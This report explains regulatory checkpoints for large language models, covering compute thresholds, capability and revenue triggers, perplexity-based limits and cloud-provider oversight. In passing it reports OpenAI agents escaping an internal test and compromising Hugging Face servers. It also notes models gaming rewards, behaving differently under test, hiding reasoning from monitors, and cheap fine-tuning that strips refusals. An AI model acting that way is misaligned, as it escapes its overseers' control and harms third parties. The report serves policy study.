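# Regulatory checkpoints for large language models, from training to operation

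## What a regulatory checkpoint is and where one can stand

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, then writes text, writes code or operates other software on request. A regulatory checkpoint is a defined point in the life of such a model at which its developer, or a company that uses it, owes a duty to a public authority, such as sending a notice, showing evidence or waiting for a decision. Engineers use "checkpoint" differently, to mean a saved copy of a partly trained model.

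Governments have long run checkpoints for medicines, aircraft and company mergers, but checkpoints for AI models are new and vary by jurisdiction. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to notify it, sometimes while training is still under way. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, California's law lets companies design their own risk practices but makes them disclose the evidence. The United States has no federal approval rule, and Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that an executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to create one. What each arrangement can achieve depends on what happens at each stage of a model's development and use, and on how much of it people outside the company can see.

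### A model's life, step by step

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, developers and contract workers first gather text, images and audio, much of it from the open internet. They remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want the model to learn, such as private details or dangerous technical knowledge. Outsiders see little of these choices. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics on which companies published least. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the team changed its indicators and added new companies between editions. Some companies did disclose less, however.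 AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers who sell in the EU must at least publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

In pre-training, the next stage, the developer runs the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad but unpolished abilities. The main decision is how much to spend, and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An outsider can see the data centre and its demand for electricity, but not what is running inside. Even the developer does not know exactly what the model will be able to do. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation,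 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn this only after training, or after deployment.

In post-training, the developer rewards some outputs, penalises others, tests the result and repeats until the model meets its specification. This process determines what the model will refuse and how it behaves when a user pressures it, but none of it is visible from outside the building. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone.

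The first users of a finished model are often the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used inside the company before release, and notes that other models may never be released. At this step, the developer decides what the model is allowed to access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal versions that comply with any request, and systems that can write to company code or launch new training runs. Internal use is not visible in the market, so a regulator knows only what the company chooses to tell, unless an accident exposes more. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without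 knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents.

At release the developer decides who gets the model, in what form and with which safeguards. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight release puts the trained parameters online for anyone to download, and nobody can take them back. A developer can still change or withdraw a hosted model after release. In June 2026, Anthropic offered one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, for the public, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. When the US government restricted both three days after the public release, Anthropic withdrew them from everyone,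 and by July 1 it had restored Fable 5 worldwide with a new filter. If the weights had been online, no order could have withdrawn the models from everyone. Outside scrutiny also begins at release, because users, researchers, journalists and competitors can try the model and publish what they find.

Most people then use the model through a product. A company that builds another firm's model into its own service is a deployer. The deployer chooses the instructions, the filters, the data the model can access and the actions it can take, so the same model may answer questions in one product and transfer money in another. Customers see how the product behaves but may not know whose model it uses.

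Once the product is in operation, developers and deployers collect feedback and performance figures. Wan and colleagues found that usage and its economic effects were also among the least disclosed topics, so outsiders see mostly the incidents that reach the press. Developers can update the system without another pre-training run, adding abilities through further fine-tuning or a connection to new information. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists re-establishing confidence after an update, with less work than rechecking the whole system, as an open research problem. Eventually the developer withdraws the model, which for open weights means only that it stops offering the download.

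### Five parts and four strengths

Any checkpoint has five parts. A trigger makes a model or a company subject to it. The company supplies evidence. An assessor, who may work for the authority or for an outside laboratory, examines it. A decision rule sets who decides, by when, and what happens if the authority doesn't respond. A consequence follows from the outcome, and from ignoring the checkpoint.

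The notice that the EU requires for its largest models has all five. The trigger is training compute above a set threshold, or the knowledge that a model will cross it, and the developer then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. The evidence includes an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, as the trade news site PPC Land reports. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm across the EU market, and the Commission accepts or rejects those arguments. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted them. These duties include testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine companies that neglect them. The developer does not have to pause training or release while it waits.

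Checkpoints differ most in how firmly they hold a company back.

| Strength | What the company must do | If the authority stays silent | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority, then carry on | The company carries on | A new café in Britain registers with its local council, which cannot refuse |
| Disclosure | Publish evidence or hand it over, then carry on | The company carries on, and readers judge for themselves | A packaged food carries a list of ingredients |
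| Review with a standstill period | File the evidence, then wait for a fixed time | The company may proceed when the time runs out | A US drug developer files its plan for a first human trial and waits 30 days |
| Approval | Wait for a yes | The company may not proceed | An airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness before it carries passengers |

The column on silence matters because an understaffed agency lets everything through under a standstill rule and holds everything up under an approval rule, whatever the merits of the models. Drug regulation uses both rules. A trial can begin if the regulator raises no objection in time, but a company cannot sell the drug without the regulator's approval.

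Advocates of approval for AI rely heavily on such precedents. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) asserts that every other safety-critical technology has a certification regime for deployment, and cites airworthiness certificates and drug approval. It also cites capital rules for finance, but these are standing requirements rather than permits, so the claim is too broad. The precedents also rely on a finished product that stays the same while it is inspected. Kwon and Casper object that internal AI systems may change continuously, call on other systems and rewrite code they depend on, so no single check captures the combined risk. A checkpoint needs an event to trigger it, and some of the most important changes may happen without a distinct event.

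A checkpoint can also be stronger in practice than on paper. The June 2026 executive order states that clearance is not mandatory, yet OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system.

### Early decisions, late evidence

A check early in a model's life can prevent a dangerous system from being created. A later check can target a particular use and leave harmless ones alone, but it may miss some routes to harm. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes this trade-off and adds that authorities can combine early and late checks. Existing rules focus more on the later stages, according to *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues,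 2026).

Their model, published in August 2026, divides the life of a system into 32 stages: six for data, nine for the model itself, five for distribution and twelve for the application. A new stage begins wherever there is a change in who could tamper with the work, what they could reach, or how they would do it. For instance, Batzolis and colleagues separate training on example answers from training on human preferences, which engineering diagrams often put in one box. They do so because an attacker would corrupt the first with doctored answers and the second with false rankings. The last stage is decommissioning, when old access keys may still work and someone may still be able to extract data from retired weights.

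The team mapped three frameworks onto these stages. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance. The EU AI Act is binding law. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard against which a company can have its management of AI certified. The researchers assigned each provision to the stage where the regulated activity takes place, and labelled it as either shaping a decision (such as which data to use) or producing evidence (such as a log, report or technical file). They counted 33 provisions, excluding those that apply throughout. Ten of the eleven provisions in the data and model stages shape decisions, while all 22 from the boundary of release onwards produce evidence. They argue that a company could therefore meet every later requirement without anyone outside having verified choices about data and alignment that are difficult or impossible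 to undo after training.

The gap appears where responsibility changes hands. When the data team passes its records to the model team, no outside body checks that they are complete. At release, the developer passes declarations and technical documents into the regulatory chain. The deployer then becomes responsible for human oversight, logging and disclosure to users, usually knowing little about the early decisions these duties depend on.

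The counts are approximate, since Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might move some provisions. The count of early provisions is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Two of the eleven come from the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models, which the paper elsewhere classes as evidence-producing. That would leave at most nine decision-shaping provisions, which barely changes the pattern. A larger problem is their statement that enforcement is absent from the early stages. Under the Commission's guidelines, duties for general-purpose models apply from the start of pre-training and continue through later modifications, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, and developers can now be fined for breaching them. The developer still makes the decisions, however. Under the EU's code of practice,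 it sets its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and should release the model only if the risks stay within that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Belfield's scheme of September 2024 would put the authority in earlier. It has four phases, each of which begins as a duty to inform and hardens over the years:

- Before a very large training run, the developer notifies the government. Later it must submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and in time it may need permission, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do.
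- The developer reports how it protects the model from theft, against standards that rise with the model's capabilities.
- Companies report on their large data centres and how they use them. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to chips picked at random, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run.
- At the "release gate", the developer shares its safety tests and independent bodies run their own. Eventually a regulator would decide whether the model may go out, and could first demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

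The advantage is that someone outside the company would examine a training run before the money is spent and the model exists. The weakness is that the examiner would have to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities, which Belfield acknowledges often become known only after training. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from increasing computing power, and concedes that the scheme would be much less useful otherwise. The shift towards post-training weakens that assumption, because a developer can now considerably improve a model after the assessment that preceded its main run. This is less of a problem for the release gate, where the finished model is tested. However, none of the four phases includes a separate gate for internal use.

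### Why several agencies have a stake

One model can concern authorities that otherwise have little to do with each other. If it can find and exploit software flaws, the agencies that defend networks need to know before attackers do. If it can guide work with dangerous pathogens, judging how much it helps requires biologists and sometimes classified information. Models can memorise personal information from their training data and leak it, which concerns privacy regulators. Consumer authorities have an interest when a chatbot misleads its users or talks to children, as do bank supervisors or medical regulators when a deployer uses the model in their sector. These concerns also arise at different stages, with privacy questions starting as early as data collection and most sector questions only once there is a product.

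The agency with the legal power to act may also not be the one with the relevant expertise. The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models as an export-control directive, although the government's stated concern was a way to bypass the models' safeguards. If each authority built its own checkpoint, a developer would face repeated requests for the same evidence, in different formats and on different timetables. Belfield expects companies to resist such requests from different countries' testing institutes, and agencies within one country could cause the same problem.

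## Which models a checkpoint applies to

No authority can examine every language model, so it matters which criterion triggers a checkpoint. A good trigger correlates closely with how dangerous a model is, and it must be something a company can measure in time and an authority can verify. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, which is easy to estimate early but is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

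### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, using the formula C = 6ND. C is the number of operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that are active for each token. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. Reading one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

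C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's main threshold. Counting every parameter would give about 6 × 10^25, which is nearly twenty times as much and above the threshold.

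| Line | Where it applies | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines | A model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | The model counts as a frontier model |

The developer of the model in the worked example would therefore have extra duties in the EU, but the model would not be a frontier model in California. The formula covers only pre-training, but the EU and California also count later training. The EU's guidelines also include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

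Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its legal provider in the EU if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the worked example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A bank that fine-tunes a model to write customer letters uses far less compute than this, so the rule spares ordinary customers. But it also misses harmful changes that need little compute, such as spending a few hundred dollars to train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

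California's law can apply before a training run ends. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The wording given in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also includes the computing power a developer "intends to use".

### Why compute and ability drift apart

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above the EU's 10^25 line by June 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than the higher line of 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*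 that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the line. If they are, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California, although many of the models it sells are not frontier models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this mainly to better algorithms. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on its research, 凤凰网 reports. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in a little over three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

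Distillation widens the gap, because a small model trained on the answers of a large one acquires some of its abilities without the compute needed to develop them from scratch. A student model with 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens uses 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the worked example. When New York's legislature first passed its frontier law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, the text also covered distilled versions of frontier models that cost more than $5 million in compute.

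Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, can make an existing base model much more capable. The law may count the operations used, but the gain per operation can be much larger than in pre-training. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the faster growth roughly coincides with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these caused the faster growth, but it fits what the companies report about individual models.

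Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens and 100 times as much on one of 100,000. None of this is training compute, so a customer with a large budget can get better results from a model than the developer's filing would suggest.

The threshold can also cover weak models, since a developer with poor methods may use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model and still have to meet every requirement. But for a safety rule the missed models matter more, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. That would bring the worked example under California's rule. It would not stop the drift, so someone would have to lower the threshold again.

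In the EU, the Commission can change the figure. California's bill originally gave the Attorney General a similar power, to adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed it by amendment, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because these are only recommendations, changing California's figure takes a new law.

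### Capability triggers

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do rather than on a proxy for it. A rule might apply to any model that completes a certain share of a set of hacking exercises, or that helps novices plan a difficult laboratory procedure better than a search engine does. The United States uses a trigger of this kind, with a classified threshold, in its review of models with advanced cyber abilities. A capability trigger covers a small distilled model that is good at finding software flaws, but not a very large model that is good only at translation.

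If a rule applies only to models with certain capabilities, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. Requiring every developer to test every model would burden thousands of harmless projects. If developers test only when they suspect a problem, a careless one may never learn that the rule applies to it. In practice, a capability trigger needs a simpler measure to select which models to test. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but it can miss small but capable models. Capability tests also give an answer later than compute estimates do, because a developer can calculate 6ND from a training plan but can't test a model until it exists.

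Scores are also less exact than a legal threshold. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If a law set its threshold at 145, the estimate would put the model just below it, but the true score could be on either side. The width of that interval equals about four months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. A general index also measures overall ability rather than danger, so a rule aimed at biological weapons would need its own test. Scores depend on how hard the tester tries and what tools the model has, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

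An earlier analysis of the same California bill, by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes amendments that gave capability a different role. Developers had to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. Compute determined which developers had to report, and the capability thresholds were part of the report. This avoids having to test every developer's models, but developers below the compute threshold never have to define capability thresholds.

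### Company triggers

A rule can also depend on the company that develops the model. California's heaviest obligations apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The threshold was $100 million in the earlier version. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, having a revenue threshold is meant to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. Revenue is easy to verify because accountants already check it, and counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the obligations by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

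Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory is building, however. A start-up may raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it has a product. It would escape the heaviest duties until at least the calendar year after its revenue passed the threshold. A test based on research spending would cover it sooner, but would need rules on what counts as AI research, since a large car maker or bank may also spend heavily on AI without building anything close to a leading model.

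In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier rules should apply to large developers rather than to individual models. Much of what can go wrong depends on how a company behaves over time, including how it protects its weights, how it uses unreleased models, and whether staff can raise concerns. Rules that apply to the company can cover all of this. They also avoid disputes over whether a model that changes every week has become a new model, and they remove the incentive to keep each training run just below a regulatory threshold.

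The compute used in a single training run has become a poor measure of a model's ability. But 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold based on a company's total computing budget or research spending would include all of these uses, whereas one based on a single training run can miss most of them.

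A rule that applies only to companies above a revenue or spending threshold would not cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model, improves it at a dangerous task and publishes the result. Nor would it cover a thief who copied the weights of a frontier model. Such a rule works as long as only the few firms that can afford to develop the most dangerous abilities have them, and distillation and cheaper training both shorten that period. The rule also covers large firms' harmless models, unless its duties vary with the model.

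Most working rules combine several tests, and how they combine them matters more than how many there are. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and also meet the revenue test. The revenue test can therefore only remove companies from the group, and a rich company whose models all stay below the compute threshold falls outside the law altogether. In the EU, a model can be covered in either of two ways. A model above 10^25 FLOP is covered automatically, though its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on criteria including its size, training data, test results and number of users. Designation can cover an efficient or distilled model, but it depends on officials noticing the model and being prepared to defend their judgement. It also makes it harder for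 companies to predict whether they will be covered.

### Limits measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company backs perplexity as the shared measure and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. The pact would be between companies,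 but a regulator could also use perplexity to trigger a checkpoint.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] )

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

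Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the technical case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a very good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods only harness it. If so, how well a model predicts should be a direct measure of its general ability. This measure is a single number that covers abilities no one has thought to test, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score does. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

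Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on text from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the recent pace, a model at 0.70 would follow the one at 0.732 in about two and a half months, so an authority that took a year to adopt a limit at 0.70 would be too late. The pace is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text, and *OpenAI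 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. If another model gave the four-token text above the same overall probability of 1/256 but divided it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit that ignored this difference would treat Anthropic as closer to the limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, but everyone would still have to measure on the same text.

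Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 gives the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

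| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

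A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz similarly argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from something other than pretraining, because its pretraining scores barely moved in those almost three years. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, and the measure has become more informative. The Anthropic rows show both patterns. Scores rose 10 points between two Sonnet models with the same loss, while in 2026 scores rise as loss falls.

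In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to leading companies' closed models, particularly if a cap pushed those companies to put all their effort into other methods.

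Kaplan's second objection, as 凤凰网 reports it, is that developers could manipulate the loss. They could adjust the last phase of training, add a second training objective or leave the format of the test text slightly unfamiliar, which would make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie, which an auditor has a better chance of detecting. Davidmanheim, replying to a similar criticism before Kaplan's article appeared, accepted that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thought that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. The two positions are fairly close, since perplexity may be fairly robust while companies use it for research and become less so once a higher perplexity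 lets them continue.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards intensive reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, Kaplan published results from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the base models got larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better because of the audit. The results also do not test his main claim, which would require comparing a small base model given heavy reinforcement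 learning with an equally capable large one given less.

OpenAI worries that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, leaving monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes that models can complete more tasks this way as loss falls, and that one of Anthropic's recent models has become better at controlling its written reasoning when told to. He answers that the models used as monitors also improve, and he considers unrestricted reinforcement learning a greater risk.

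Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training: a broad capability index, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain in that research. Together, these cover more of what makes a model dangerous than perplexity or compute alone. A regulator would also have more to decide, because the measures will sometimes conflict, as loss and capability did for GPT-4.5 and o3, and a legal trigger has to specify which one counts.

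## Checkpoints before and during training

To train a frontier model, a company must secure tens of thousands of chips, assemble its data and decide how large the run will be. These steps leave records that an authority could see before the model exists. Once training starts, saved copies of the unfinished model give the first direct evidence of what it can do, but examining them burdens the developer more than checking the earlier records does.

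### Reports from compute providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these companies as intermediaries, much as governments use banks to fight money laundering. A cloud company would check who its customers are, keep records of their use, help verify what developers tell the authorities and, in some cases, cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

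Without reading a customer's files, a provider can see from its billing records how many chips the customer used and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the training compute. The pattern of activity also helps distinguish training from ordinary use, because a training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while a finished model handles many separate requests that rise and fall with demand. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably detect frontier training and estimate its size. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not tell what the model was learning from or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Reinforcement learning probably makes detection harder, because much of its computation goes into generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

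*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that compute providers check their customers, adapting the checks that banks make on new customers. Customers would state broadly what they want the chips for, and providers would watch for use that doesn't fit, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model. Providers would report high-risk customers to the government. A request for far more compute than current leading models need could be one warning sign. Providers would also share information, since a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them to avoid attention.

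These checks are weakest where the developer owns the data centre, because the provider is then reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would still extend the duties to such companies, so that none could avoid them by calling its computing internal.

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It did not cover domestic customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a provider would have had to report only what it had "knowledge" of. Knowledge included being aware that something was highly probable, so a provider could not deliberately ignore the signs, but one with poor monitoring might honestly have had nothing to report. The rule was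 still listed as a proposal in a March 2025 copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

The United States has since gone further with Chinese customers. Export conditions from January (Federal Register, 2026) already required recipients of certain advanced chips in China to screen for unauthorised remote users. A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reviews applications case by case. If a centre takes on such customers later, its operator or owner needs a licence, and centres that already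 serve them have 90 days to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run at 40% of that speed would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP, but only about four months to match the compute of DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size on rented chips without exceeding the threshold. The rule also depends on the customer rather than the model, so it does not cover an American company's training run, whatever its size.

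### Training data

Data-protection law applies as soon as a developer collects personal data. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text on European law, explains that the developer is likely to be the "controller", the party legally responsible for the data. The developer must have a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest, for each source that contains personal data, including public web pages. It must also use no more personal data than it needs. A written record of its reasoning will help if an authority opens an inquiry.

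An authority therefore usually sees the record only if it asks. Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, makes one exception. A developer must consult the authority before processing the data if its assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases. But the developer carries out the assessment, so it does not have to consult the authority if it considers its safeguards sufficient.

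Regulators therefore act late. Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, partly because it saw no legal basis for using personal data in training. Once a model is trained, a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from it, though leaving that data out beforehand would have been simple.

Copyright duties have a similar timing problem. The EU requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. The policy affects what developers may collect before training, but they do not have to publish a summary of the training content until the model goes on the market. According to Mondaq's *Transparency Requirements re Training Data and Compliance with Copyright Law*, some transparency duties do not apply to open-source models if nobody makes money from them and key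 technical information is public.

An authority could ask for the summary and a list of what the developer filtered out before the training run. The developer must prepare most of this anyway, so the extra burden would be small unless the authority could delay the run. The list might show, for example, whether the developer had removed detailed papers on dangerous pathogens, but not how well the filter worked or what the model could still learn from the remaining text.

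### Notice of a large run

In the EU, the two-week period for notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold can begin before training ends. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that developers plan their training and allocate compute in advance, so they can know early whether a model will cross the threshold. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, developers should estimate the total training compute before starting a large run and notify the Commission if it meets the threshold.

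Suppose a developer plans to use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate over 90 days. The developer knows from this plan that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. If the two weeks for notice started only when the run crossed the threshold, on day 25, the deadline would be day 39. The answer is less clear if the developer plans to stop just below the threshold and continue only if the results are good.

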